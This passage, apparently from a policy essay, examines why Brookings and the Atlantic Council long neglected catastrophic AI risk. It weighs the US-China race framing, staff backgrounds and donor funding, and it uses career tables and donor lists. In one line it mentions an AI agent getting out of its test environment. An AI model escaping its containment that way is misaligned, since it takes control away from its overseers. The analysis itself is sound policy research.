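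Edelman mainly argued that power comes from using AI throughout an economy rather than from reaching some level of capability first. Some American companies had told him privately that they were uncomfortable with Chinese open models but would run them anyway, because they cost 5 percent as much as American ones. Chan said the chip controls were slowing the training of Chinese models but had also pushed China into trying to rebuild almost the entire global chip industry at home.

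Edelman and Chan both rejected the race, but that didn't lead either of them to worry about loss of control. Edelman worried most that an accident, such as a downed plane or a misfiring anti-aircraft system with some AI in it, would turn into a war because neither government had time to explain itself. He cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. He mentioned self-improving AI only to say that he didn't want to discuss it. Chan still wanted an American lead in a few narrow areas, above all cyberattack and defense. He said it would be bad for the United States if China had a model like Mythos first and could try it on American networks.

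Colin Kahl, who was head of policy at the Pentagon under Biden, raises a similar objection to the idea of an AI race. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, he argued that the United States and China were not converging on the same path to AI leadership. He still thought in terms of competition. He and Mitre had counted at least five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including one to bring AI into national security agencies and another to bring it into the economy.

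The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson went furthest, arguing on the website Lawfare that military competition, unlike a race, has no finish line. To win for good, they wrote, a country would have to conquer its rival or threaten it with destruction. They also argued that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that the leader's progress helps its competitors advance. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Anthropic caught Chinese developers using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. The commission's feedback loop doesn't seem to apply either, since customers switch easily between AI models.

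Arbel and Tokson admitted some exceptions, such as stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines. Countries have kept leads in these for decades because they depend on factories and on skills that can't be copied digitally. By that reasoning, a lead in chips should last much longer than a lead in models, which helps the case for export controls.

They also saw that AI able to improve itself might give the leader a lasting advantage, but they doubted it would, because they expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. That exception looks more important now, because METR found five months later that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research a good deal. It doesn't follow that anyone should race. Arbel and Tokson thought that building superintelligence before knowing how to align it would be "collective suicide with extra steps", whichever country did it.

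### What China seems to want

The race to AGI needs two runners, and the evidence that the Chinese government is one of them is thin. Chan's phrase for Chinese policymakers was that they are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, much as they once wanted the internet there. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article from the spring of 2026 in a publication about AI policy, gives the most detail:

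- China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence.
- The five-year plan released in March 2026 does mention general AI, but only as something whose "development paths" the country will explore.
- The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as it would probably have to for a serious state project to build AGI.
- Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they are pursuing AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

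Defenders of the rivalry view can reasonably reply that China may be concentrating on adoption partly because it can't get enough chips to do anything else. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said in the Transformer article that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to rely entirely on scale. If the chip shortage is part of the reason, some of the evidence that China isn't racing is really evidence that the export controls work, and China's priorities might change if Washington lifted them. The plans also show only what the government is willing to publish.

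The other half of the reply is that the rivalry matters even without AGI. An army with good AI in its drone factories is dangerous even if China isn't pursuing superintelligence. Ryan Fedasiuk, interviewed in *FP Week in Review*, cared less about whose model was ahead than about how computing power affects the balance between the two countries. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepted that the competition was real but disputed that the first country to reach AGI would win permanently.

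This reply keeps rivalry as a subject but makes it less urgent. If the contest is about adoption over decades, it is an ordinary economic and military competition, and a few months spent testing a new model would not decide it. The urgent version, in which any delay could be fatal, requires something like AGI as the prize. The historian Ferguson (2026) took the race seriously and drew a gloomier conclusion. He described two "barely controlled" races, one among companies and one between superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

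### How fear of AGI fed the race

Some of the people who did the most to bring about the race were worried about catastrophic AI. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo traced the chip controls to an idea from AI safety circles called compute governance. Training an advanced model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. Unlike data or algorithms, chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, so controlling them is a way to control who builds dangerous AI. The early proposals addressed misuse by anyone, but according to Triolo, the focus shifted to China in 2021 and 2022.

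Nick Bostrom's idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that whoever holds it can dominate everyone else, also made the shift easier. Bostrom was discussing how open AI development should be, not great-power competition. But if AGI would give its owner such an advantage, an authoritarian government that built it first could dominate the world permanently. That would be a catastrophe by most people's definition, and possibly an existential one, even if the AGI did exactly what that government wanted.

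Several of the same people later worked in government. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford, served on the NSCAI, and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The Transformer article, relying on reporting by *WIRED*, attributes the key work on the 2022 controls to Matheny and others who had worked at CSET and the White House science office, among them Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. CSET's funders included Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks.

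This shows that people with such worries were in the right positions, but it is weaker evidence of why the administration acted. Allen attributed the controls to military AI, and the NSCAI had recommended a narrower version in 2021 on military and human rights grounds while showing little interest in AGI. The controls also came a month before ChatGPT's release, and the Transformer article dates the administration's serious concern about AGI to the months after that release. Fear of AGI was therefore probably one of several motives in October 2022, and a stronger one for the rules that followed.

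The link is plainer in what people wrote later. In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes." By 2024 he was proposing that democracies scale up AI quickly and deny their rivals the chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that year that "the free world's very survival" depended on beating China to AGI. That November, according to MeriTalk, a congressional advisory body on China recommended first a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a discussion on a forum popular with people who work on AI risk, participants argued over whether they were partly to blame. One doubted it, because the consensus in their community seemed to be against starting a war between great powers. Another replied that a fair part of Aschenbrenner's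 influence still came from the community's ideas.

By September 2025, catastrophic AI risk and rivalry with China overlapped enough as subjects that Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collected papers on whether the greater danger lay in the uncertain period before AGI or in the race itself. A paper on chip controls therefore does not necessarily neglect catastrophic risk. An Atlantic Council analyst who defended the controls in 2023 was defending a policy that some safety researchers had helped devise. The race view mainly leaves out the danger from an American system that nobody can control, which denying chips to China does not address.

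### Whether the companies sold the race

The Transformer article also argues that technology companies promoted the race because it suited them. It lists many cases in which they asked for something in the name of competing with China:

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, 2018 | Fewer restrictions on technology such as facial recognition |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI |
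| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More data centers, wider government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia | Freedom to export chips |

OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was "a sales pitch."

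The companies clearly used the race as an argument, but they didn't necessarily create it. China's plan, Putin's speech and the NSCAI's charter all came from governments. Anthropic and Nvidia also wanted opposite policies, so the race looks more like an existing argument that anyone could use than a single industry campaign. The companies probably had more effect on what Washington did about China, especially on safety testing, than on whether it worried about China.

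The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also supports the center where the article's author is a resident journalist. The foundation wants stricter safety rules, so it gains if readers distrust the argument companies use against them. But the author also described the foundation's links to CSET and RAND, and through them to the people who shaped the export controls, which is unflattering to the foundation. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, reached a similar view of the companies from a very different starting point. He put the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero, which looks rash after the progress of 2026, but his point about incentives doesn't depend on that estimate. He thought that defense contractors gained from the prospect of a Chinese victory, and that AI companies gained from safety rules that would burden smaller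 competitors.

Company influence is easier to believe at the Atlantic Council than at Brookings. Most members of the Atlantic Council's AI commission came from technology companies, and they reported on how America could stay ahead. The director of Brookings' China Center was already objecting to the arms-race comparison in the Blueprint series years before most of the company lobbying.

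## The explanation from staff backgrounds

A more innocent explanation than company influence is that the institutes' staff were experts in other subjects. This would explain their focus if people write about the problems they were trained to study. A lawyer writing about AI would then focus on privacy and liability, and a reporter who had covered the Cold War would focus on competition between two powers. Institutes would also have to hire for the programs they already have, so that new scholars tend to resemble the existing ones. If both are true, an institute could neglect the risk of an AI catastrophe for years without anyone deciding to neglect it.

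Brookings' own announcements support the claim about hiring. When Darrell West came from Brown University in 2008 to run Governance Studies, Brookings quoted its president, Strobe Talbott, praising how well West's record covered "the full range of challenges facing American politics." The publications in West's *Curriculum Vita* (2017) begin with campaigns, television advertising and public opinion, and later turn to digital government and mobile phones. In 2010 Brookings founded the Center for Technology Innovation, with West as director, to cover what it called the "policy, legal, regulatory, and ethical aspects" of new technologies. When Cameron Kerry, a former Commerce Department lawyer, joined three years later, Brookings reported that West looked forward to his contributions to "our technology policy and international trade research."

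AI thus became the responsibility of a center that had hired people for their knowledge of telecommunications, privacy and trade. The hiring announcements name only the people Brookings took on, so they don't show whether it ever turned down a specialist in AI safety.

### Thirteen careers

The table below covers thirteen people who shaped the two institutes' work on AI. The eight from Brookings are two directors of its AI initiative (Meserole and Tabassi), two directors of the Center for Technology Innovation (West and Turner Lee), and four scholars who wrote prominently about AI policy. The five from the Atlantic Council are its president, the two most senior people in its technology programs, and the co-chairs of its AI commission, who are not on its staff. The details come from official biographies and résumés. The selection favors senior people, and it leaves out China specialists such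 as Ryan Hass and Kyle Chan, as well as junior researchers, who may be more likely to have studied computer science.

| Institute | Person | Training | Earlier or main employer | Main AI theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Darrell West | Political science | Brown University | Jobs, robotics, governance |
| Brookings | Nicol Turner Lee | Sociology | Multicultural Media, Telecom, and Internet Council | Discrimination, unequal access |
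| Brookings | Tom Wheeler | Not stated | Federal Communications Commission | Oversight of companies |
| Brookings | Cameron Kerry | Law | Commerce Department | Privacy, international cooperation |
| Brookings | Mark MacCarthy | Philosophy, economics | Software & Information Industry Association | Regulation, privacy, ethics |
| Brookings | Chris Meserole | Political science, divinity | None listed (came as a doctoral student) | Surveillance, extremism, security |
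| Brookings | Anton Korinek | Economics | University of Virginia | Economics and control of advanced AI |
| Brookings | Elham Tabassi | Electrical engineering | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Testing, standards |
| Atlantic Council | Frederick Kempe | Journalism | *Wall Street Journal* | Rivalry with China |
| Atlantic Council | Graham Brookie | Not stated | White House, National Security Council | Technology and geopolitics |
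| Atlantic Council | Tess deBlanc-Knowles | Security studies | National Science Foundation | Federal AI policy |
| Atlantic Council | Ron Ash | Business, information systems, finance | Accenture | Government use of AI |
| Atlantic Council | Kemba Walden | Law | Office of the National Cyber Director | Cybersecurity |

None of the thirteen lists a degree in computer science or machine learning. Tabassi comes closest, having worked on machine learning and computer vision at NIST from 1999 and invented a way of judging fingerprint images that is now a global standard, according to Brookings' *Elham Tabassi*. Meserole also had hands-on experience, but as a social scientist. Meserole (2017) listed a working paper that applied machine learning to veil bans and foreign fighters in Syria, and Meserole (2020) listed TensorFlow, a standard tool for building neural networks.

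The most common background is the federal government, where seven of the thirteen had worked: Wheeler, Kerry, MacCarthy, Tabassi, Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and Walden. Several had also represented companies. Wheeler ran the trade associations for the cable and wireless industries before he regulated both, according to Brookings' *Tom Wheeler*. Kerry and Walden are lawyers, and Kempe is the only career journalist.

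Security experience is concentrated at the Atlantic Council. Graham Brookie's longest government job was advising the president's chief aide on homeland security and counterterrorism, according to the Atlantic Council's *Graham Brookie*. The Council's *Tess deBlanc-Knowles* says that deBlanc-Knowles had directed research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. That may help explain why the Council's commission took up the earlier commission's plan for research spending, though the plan had many other supporters.

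Staff careers closely match the themes of the work. Kempe covered the summits between Reagan and Gorbachev as a newspaper journalist and later wrote a book about Kennedy, Khrushchev and Berlin, according to the Atlantic Council's *Frederick Kempe*. His treatment of AI as something for Trump and Xi to settle fits that background. Walden was one of the first members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, according to Paladin Capital Group's *Kemba Walden*. The commission she co-chaired asked the government to replace that board after the government had dissolved it.

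Turner Lee had studied broadband use among minorities before she came to Brookings. In 2023, the year of the extinction statement, she launched an AI Equity Lab there. Brookings' *Nicol Turner Lee* lists eight media appearances between October 2025 and May 2026, on subjects such as rural data centers, children's mental health and AI in schools. None is described as dealing with catastrophic risk, although journalists helped choose the subjects.

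The explanation best fits the Atlantic Council's work from the spring of 2026, which took attackers and weapons more seriously than loss of control. People who have worked on security know about attackers and weapons, whatever the technology. DeBlanc-Knowles had worked in the Pentagon office for countering weapons of mass destruction, according to NSF, the science agency she later joined. Security specialists are probably less familiar with the idea of a system that acts against its developer's wishes.

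The commission's membership shows a similar bias. Six of the eighteen commissioners the Atlantic Council named worked in public policy, government affairs or external affairs, at AMD, Nvidia, Anthropic, Siemens, Google and Meta. Anthropic and Google both employ safety researchers, but their commissioners were people whose job was dealing with governments. Microsoft's commissioner, however, ran its Office of Responsible AI. Job titles also don't show what the commissioners studied.

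The influence of training is also hard to separate from that of commercial interest. Ash runs the Accenture subsidiary that supplies AI to federal agencies, and Accenture's *Ron Ash* describes the commission's work as a framework for adopting trusted AI "at speed and scale". He might favor such adoption because of his expertise or because his company sells AI.

Even when someone has no commercial interest, writing about a subject that matches their degree doesn't prove that the degree caused the choice. A person who cares about inequality is more likely to study sociology, and might well have written about unequal access to AI without the degree. The claim that training stops people from seeing the danger also fails for two of the Brookings scholars. West had heard the argument about machines enslaving people and dismissed it. MacCarthy has a doctorate in philosophy and teaches AI ethics,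 according to Brookings' *Mark MacCarthy*. He explained the alignment problem at length before deciding that there was plenty of time to solve it.

### Korinek, Meserole and Tabassi

Korinek is a clear counterexample to the idea that researchers' disciplines determine their subjects. He specialized in financial crises and international capital flows until 2018, when his first publications on AI appeared (Korinek 2025). In December 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT, Brookings published his case for an agency to regulate advanced AI, which drew lessons about control from leaked Facebook documents. The following year he organized a conference on the governance of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Brookings held it jointly with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then in Oxford, and so had already co-hosted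 an event on advanced AI before the webinar of September 2023.

His training did shape how he approached the subject. In earlier papers he had treated volatile capital flows as an externality and proposed taxing borrowers for the harm they did to others. His idea of social alignment applies similar reasoning to AI. But thousands of economists understand externalities, and few of them wrote about controlling advanced AI in 2021. He differed from them partly because he had regular contact with safety researchers. From 2021 to 2024 he led the Centre's work on the economics of AI, and he co-wrote its July 2023 white paper on regulating frontier models. Such contact may matter more than a degree does, although he may have sought it out because he was already interested.

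Brookings' programs may have influenced even Korinek. His résumé lists nine non-academic pieces for Brookings between December 2021 and July 2024. Only two, the one on an agency and another on Twitter's recommendation system, are about controlling or aligning AI. The rest deal with jobs, productivity, language models as a research tool, capital controls, household debt and the metaverse. The Centre, rather than Brookings, published the white paper on frontier AI.

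Meserole's career is a more direct test, because he changed employers. He had two degrees from Yale Divinity School and had written his doctoral dissertation on religious conflict. He started at Brookings in the Foreign Policy program, working on the Middle East, and moved to the AI initiative in 2019 as its deputy director (Meserole 2021). His writing from those years is about digital authoritarianism, disinformation and terrorists' use of technology.

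On 25 October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum named Chris Meserole its first director, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (2023). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the Forum that July. In the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the companies also announced more than $10 million for outside research, mainly on ways to test models for dangerous capabilities.

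Three months earlier, in the Brookings webinar on world politics, Meserole had described Washington's debate about AI without mentioning catastrophe. His education hadn't changed between July and October, but he now worked for an organization that existed to deal with frontier AI. This suggests that an employer's purpose affects what people work on more than their degrees do. But the change may have been smaller than it looks. Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole* credits him with organizing unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese on AI and national security, with a focus on safety and testing. The Forum had a reason to stress experience that suited his new job, but if the account is right, he was interested in safety before he left Brookings.

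With his departure, Brookings also lost one of its few scholars with practical experience of machine learning, and fifteen months passed before it named Tabassi as the initiative's new director. She arrived on 10 March 2025, having been the lead author of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a widely used guide for organizations that build or use AI. MDWiki's *Elham Tabassi* adds that she was appointed chief technology officer of the federal AI Safety Institute, created in 2024. Brookings' everyday publications on AI still showed no marked turn toward catastrophic risk for another eighteen months. That suggests technical knowledge wasn't what Brookings lacked, although a director can't do much about this alone, given how independent its scholars are.

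Professional training can't explain why West, Wheeler and Kempe changed emphasis in September 2026, since none of them had retrained. It does help explain why Wheeler asked who would supervise the companies and Kempe asked what two presidents should say to each other. It may also help explain why the change didn't come sooner, if people who couldn't judge the technical arguments themselves waited for something like the attack on Hugging Face.

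### Would engineers have judged differently?

Computer scientists disagree about extinction too. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They answered four differently worded questions about the chance of extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5 percent on three of the questions and 10 percent on the fourth, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, DailyAI reported. An institute that hired such researchers at random would have had a staff divided on the question.

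Some researchers objected to the survey's questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that the questions assumed somebody would eventually build AI able to do every task. He wanted careful risk analysis instead of questions about how much to worry. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the question about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

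This disagreement rules out only the simplest version of the explanation, that anyone with technical training would have put catastrophe first. Technically trained staff who disagreed about catastrophic risk would probably still have published more about it than Brookings did, if only because they would have argued about it in print.

Knowledge of AI safety may matter more than a technical degree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, many were unfamiliar with specific AI safety concepts, and the least concerned were the least familiar with them. If ignorance of these concepts explains the lack of concern, a political scientist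 could learn many of them in a few weeks of reading. Causation could also run the other way, since people who aren't worried have little reason to learn these concepts.

People who study institutions may also notice things that engineers miss. At the Brookings webinar, for example, Hendrycks described races between companies, a problem economists and regulators have long studied in other industries. Wheeler had seen self-regulation as both a lobbyist and a regulator. Kerry drafted privacy legislation in the Obama administration. At Brookings he leads the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which brings together officials and experts from several countries to discuss regulation and standards, according to Brookings' *Cameron F. Kerry*.

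The agreements in Amodei's plan for slowing down require that kind of experience. An engineer who understands how an agent got out of its test environment may not know how to persuade Beijing to accept inspections. Brookings had people who knew about such negotiations. But before September 2026, only two of the eight Brookings scholars in the table, Korinek and MacCarthy, seem to have written about catastrophic risk at any length.

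## The explanation from donors

Brookings could have hired more scholars like Korinek if someone had offered to pay for them. Brookings and the Atlantic Council both rely on gifts and grants, and some of the money comes from technology companies, arms makers and governments, all of which have an interest in how policymakers in Washington think about AI.

Donors could have influenced the work on AI in three ways. A donor could dictate conclusions, which would probably leave evidence such as emails, altered drafts or a scholar with a complaint. A donor could also determine which programs exist by funding research on some subjects and not others. Grant records would show this, and papers on a subject would tend to appear after the funding for it. Finally, scholars could avoid whatever might displease a donor without being asked to. This is the hardest to detect because unwritten articles leave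 no record, so the evidence would have to come from interviews or from finding donors whom an institute never criticizes.

### The donor lists

Brookings' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers gifts from July 2024 to June 2025. Amazon gave between $500,000 and $999,999, Meta and the arms maker Northrop Grumman between $250,000 and $499,999 each, and Microsoft between $100,000 and $249,999. Lockheed Martin gave less than $50,000. The Swedish, Norwegian and British governments also gave. Brookings' *BI FY25 2nd half Contributor Update* (2026) adds Google.org, Google's charitable arm, in the same range as Amazon.

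Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together gave Brookings at most $1.75 million, less than 2 percent of its annual budget of nearly $100 million. Most of the donors of $2 million or more, such as the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and Phil Knight, the founder of Nike, have no obvious stake in AI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the donor list, and Brookings does not let companies or governments give anonymously. But individuals and private foundations can ask for anonymity, so a rich AI investor could be among the unnamed donors.

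The Atlantic Council depends more on governments and the defense industry. According to its *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026), donors of $1 million or more included the US Defense and State Departments, the embassy of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the federal government. Amazon's cloud business and the Swedish arms maker Saab gave between $500,000 and $999,999. Google and Northrop Grumman were in the next range down, followed by Meta, Microsoft and Lockheed Martin. Nvidia and Palantir each gave less than $100,000. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on this list either.

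The Atlantic Council doesn't name a sponsor for its AI commission on the commission's web page, *The GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, or in the acknowledgments of the commission's report. Eighteen of the 21 co-chairs and commissioners came from outside organizations. Eight of those organizations, or companies in the same group, did donate to the Council in 2025: Accenture, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Paladin Capital Group and Snowflake. Together they gave between $1.55 million and $3.35 million, about 2 to 5 percent of the Council's 2024 income.

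A seat on the commission was probably more useful to a company than a donation. Anthropic had a seat without appearing on the honor roll, and could argue for its views as directly as any donor. Members also had conflicting aims, as Nvidia and Anthropic did on chip exports. The commission asked for "calibrated export controls", which each company could interpret in its own way.

### What the investigations found

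The best evidence that donors sometimes interfere comes from reporting on other subjects. In *Foreign Powers Buy Influence at Think Tanks*, published in the *New York Times* in September 2014, Eric Lipton, Brooke Williams and Nicholas Confessore reported that foreign governments were giving tens of millions of dollars to American think tanks. Qatar had agreed to give Brookings $14.8 million over four years. Saleem Ali, a former visiting fellow at Brookings' center in Doha, said he learned at his job interview that he could not criticize the Qatari government in his papers.

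The same article covered a dispute at the Atlantic Council. Michele Dunne, who ran its Middle East center, had called for the United States to suspend military aid to Egypt after the army took power in 2013. Bahaa Hariri, the center's main donor, phoned to complain, and Dunne left within months. Kempe denied acting on Hariri's behalf and said that Dunne had wanted to spend more time on research. Hariri still gave the Council at least $500,000 in 2025.

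Lipton and Williams turned to corporate donors in August 2016, in *How Think Tanks Amplify Corporate America's Influence*. They used internal memos and correspondence, which revealed much more than a donor list can. One of their main cases was the home builder Lennar, which donated $400,000 to Brookings while Brookings was helping to promote the company's redevelopment project in San Francisco. Brookings denied that donations had compromised its research.

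The Quincy Institute, a think tank that campaigns against a militarized foreign policy, took a more systematic approach in 2025. For its *Big Ideas and Big Money*, Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout collected the 2019 to 2023 donor lists of fifty prominent American think tanks and counted money from foreign governments, the US government and roughly a hundred large defense contractors. When a list gave only a range, they used the lowest figure. The Atlantic Council received the most from both foreign governments ($20.8 million) and contractors ($10.2 million). Brookings received the second most from foreign governments ($17.1 million). The Council also received the most contractor money in 2024, $2.53 million, according to the institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026).

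These totals can't show much about whether donors shaped the work on AI. Freeman and Cleveland-Stout left out most technology companies and all private foundations because they lacked the resources to track every kind of donor. They also wrote that their data doesn't imply causation, since donors may look for people who already agree with them. That seems likely at the Atlantic Council, which supported a strong Atlantic alliance decades before anyone there wrote about AI.

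Their evidence that money affects research comes instead from documents and interviews that other people gathered. In 2016 CNAS accepted $250,000 for a private study of whether the UAE should join an agreement restricting exports of missile technology. Its chief executive sent the proposal to the UAE's ambassador and asked whether it was what he had in mind. The Atlantic Council once let the same ambassador comment on a draft report about Iran. The author accepted some of his smaller changes but kept her main argument. Barry Pavel, a senior Council official at the time, said the Council hears donors' opinions and passes them on to the authors.

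The Quincy Institute relied on Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas for evidence of self-censorship. They interviewed dozens of current and former think tank staff, as well as grant managers, about nuclear weapons policy. One grant manager said that recipients know they "might not be funded next time around if they're very disloyal." Interviews like these are probably the best evidence available, though people with a grievance may be more willing to talk.

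Both institutes have policies against such pressure. Brookings has rules on its scholars' independence. The Atlantic Council requires every donor to agree that the Council controls the content and conclusions of its work, and the AI commission's report cites that rule. If followed, these policies prevent donors from dictating conclusions, but they can't provide money for a program that no donor wants to fund.

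### MacCarthy's article and Meta

None of these cases concerns AI. The closest thing to an AI case is a note under MacCarthy's July 2025 article on existential risk, in which Brookings disclosed that Meta is "a general, unrestricted donor" and stated that no donation had influenced the article.

A reader who suspects donor influence can point to some evidence. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement, and MacCarthy thought Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had probably given the best summary of the prospects for general intelligence. MacCarthy also cited a paper in which LeCun and Jacob Browning argued that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe."

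Still, LeCun was among the most famous critics of language models, and a skeptic would have cited him whoever employed him.

An unrestricted gift supports the whole institution, so Meta had not paid for the article. MacCarthy had plenty of evidence for his argument, including the survey of AI researchers and an Apple paper on the limits of "reasoning" models. Meta's position was also shifting. Eleven days before the article appeared, the company had announced a laboratory to build superintelligence. MacCarthy's doubts about general intelligence did little to help a company that was recruiting people to build something beyond it.

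Brookings scholars have generally been willing to criticize their donors. Wheeler objected to letting AI companies define their own oversight, although Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all develop AI and give to Brookings. Brookings also included AI safety in the annual report in which it thanks its donors. It credits a dialogue between its scholars and Tsinghua University in Beijing with informing the agreement that Presidents Biden and Xi announced in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. That dialogue was work on catastrophic risk, and it began in 2019, well before ChatGPT.

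Meta cut its donations to the Atlantic Council from at least $1 million in 2023, according to the council's *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024), to less than $250,000 in 2025. This allows a rough test. If fear of offending Meta had kept people at the council quiet, they should have become bolder after the cut. Kempe did start writing about dangerous models in April 2026, but the release of Mythos is a much better explanation for that.

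### Paying for programs

It is much easier to show that donors helped decide which programs exist. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for AI and labor initiative* records $400,000 for Brookings over two years from February 2025. Brookings scholars had already studied automation for years, so Ford was expanding work on a subject they had chosen.

The State Department went further at the Atlantic Council, putting $1.3 million into a program called AI Connect, according to the Council's *GeoTech Center*. According to the Stimson Center, the program was meant to help low- and middle-income countries take part in AI policy and to promote trustworthy AI as set out in recommendations by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The Council probably would not have run a program like it on that scale without the department's money.

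A smaller grant may have influenced the AI commission's report. Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Cyber Statecraft Initiative* lists $250,000 for a Council program to advocate policies on secure open-source software, starting in October 2025. The commission began work that month, and in June it asked the government to pay for security audits of such software. The timing suggests a link, though core support usually funds work that a grantee is already doing.

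### Safety philanthropy

Critics of the institutes' donors should apply the same standard to the people who warned of catastrophe. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through an organization called Horizon. The fellows worked in offices that were writing AI policy, and critics feared they would draw attention away from present harms. According to Transformer, the foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

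The table draws on the foundation's published grants database and on the two institutes' donor lists. Good Ventures is the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy mostly directed.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CSET at Georgetown | $55 million over five years, from 2019 | Founding the center |
| RAND | More than $15 million in 2023 | AI and biosecurity |
| CNAS | $5,149,398 over three years | AI policy and governance |
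| Wilson Center | $400,000 over two years | AI policy seminars |
| Georgetown | $246,564 in 2021 | Fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy |
| Brookings | $100,000 | Work in India and China |
| Atlantic Council | At least $1 million in 2025 | Not stated |

The funder was unusually frank about its reasons for the Wilson Center grant. In the copy kept as Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series*, it says the seminars could help "identify and empower influential experts", which it calls a key part of its AI policy strategy. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* and Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Policy Fellowship (2021)* both list their grants under potential risks from advanced AI. So the foundation was openly paying for attention to a subject it considered neglected, much as Ford did with AI and labor.

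Applicants may also adjust their views to suit a safety funder. In a call for AI governance proposals, reproduced by Granted AI, Coefficient Giving tells applicants that familiarity with its perspective will probably improve their chances, and it suggests readings that include an essay on AI takeover. The foundation also says it expects many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. Even so, a researcher who needs the grant has a reason to emphasize takeover, just as a Brookings scholar has a reason to soften criticism of Meta.

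Donors also funded institutions led by people who were already interested, such as Jason Matheny, who founded CSET and was running RAND when it received the 2023 grants. Open Philanthropy made the programs at both institutions much larger, but it did not have to persuade him that the subject mattered.

Brookings seems to have received very little of this money. The $100,000 grant listed in Longterm Wiki's *Brookings Institution* was unrelated to AI risk. Founders Pledge, a charity that supports work on catastrophic risks among other causes, gave Brookings between $50,000 and $99,999 in the 2025 fiscal year, but the donor list does not state the purpose. Some help also came indirectly, since Open Philanthropy funded the Centre for the Governance of AI, which held the 2022 conference with Brookings.

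The Atlantic Council's case is harder to interpret. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was one of its largest donors in 2025, though it was not among the million-dollar donors in 2023 or in the Atlantic Council's *2022 Honor roll of contributors* (2023). The donation came shortly before the Council began to focus more on dangerous models. But the foundation also funds work on subjects such as air quality, so the donation may have had nothing to do with AI.

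### The companies that warned of extinction

Corporate money is a poor explanation for silence about catastrophe, because some of the companies were talking about it. The head of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, and Google gives to both institutes. The British government, which hosted the Bletchley Park summit, also gives to both. A scholar eager to please either donor might have written more about catastrophic risk. The theory fits Meta better, though, and OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives signed the statement, appear on neither donor list.

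Companies have a clearer interest in the remedies. A company loses little by warning of extinction, but it could lose a lot of money if a regulator had the power to block a new model. If corporate donors had shaped the institutes' work, the scholars there would probably have discussed the danger freely but pushed less for binding rules.

The Atlantic Council's commission fits that pattern fairly well, since it named dangers of advanced models but didn't propose giving anyone the power to stop a release. Its members, mostly from technology companies, could have reached that position without any donations. Brookings doesn't fit, because its scholars called for a federal AI law and a dedicated agency.

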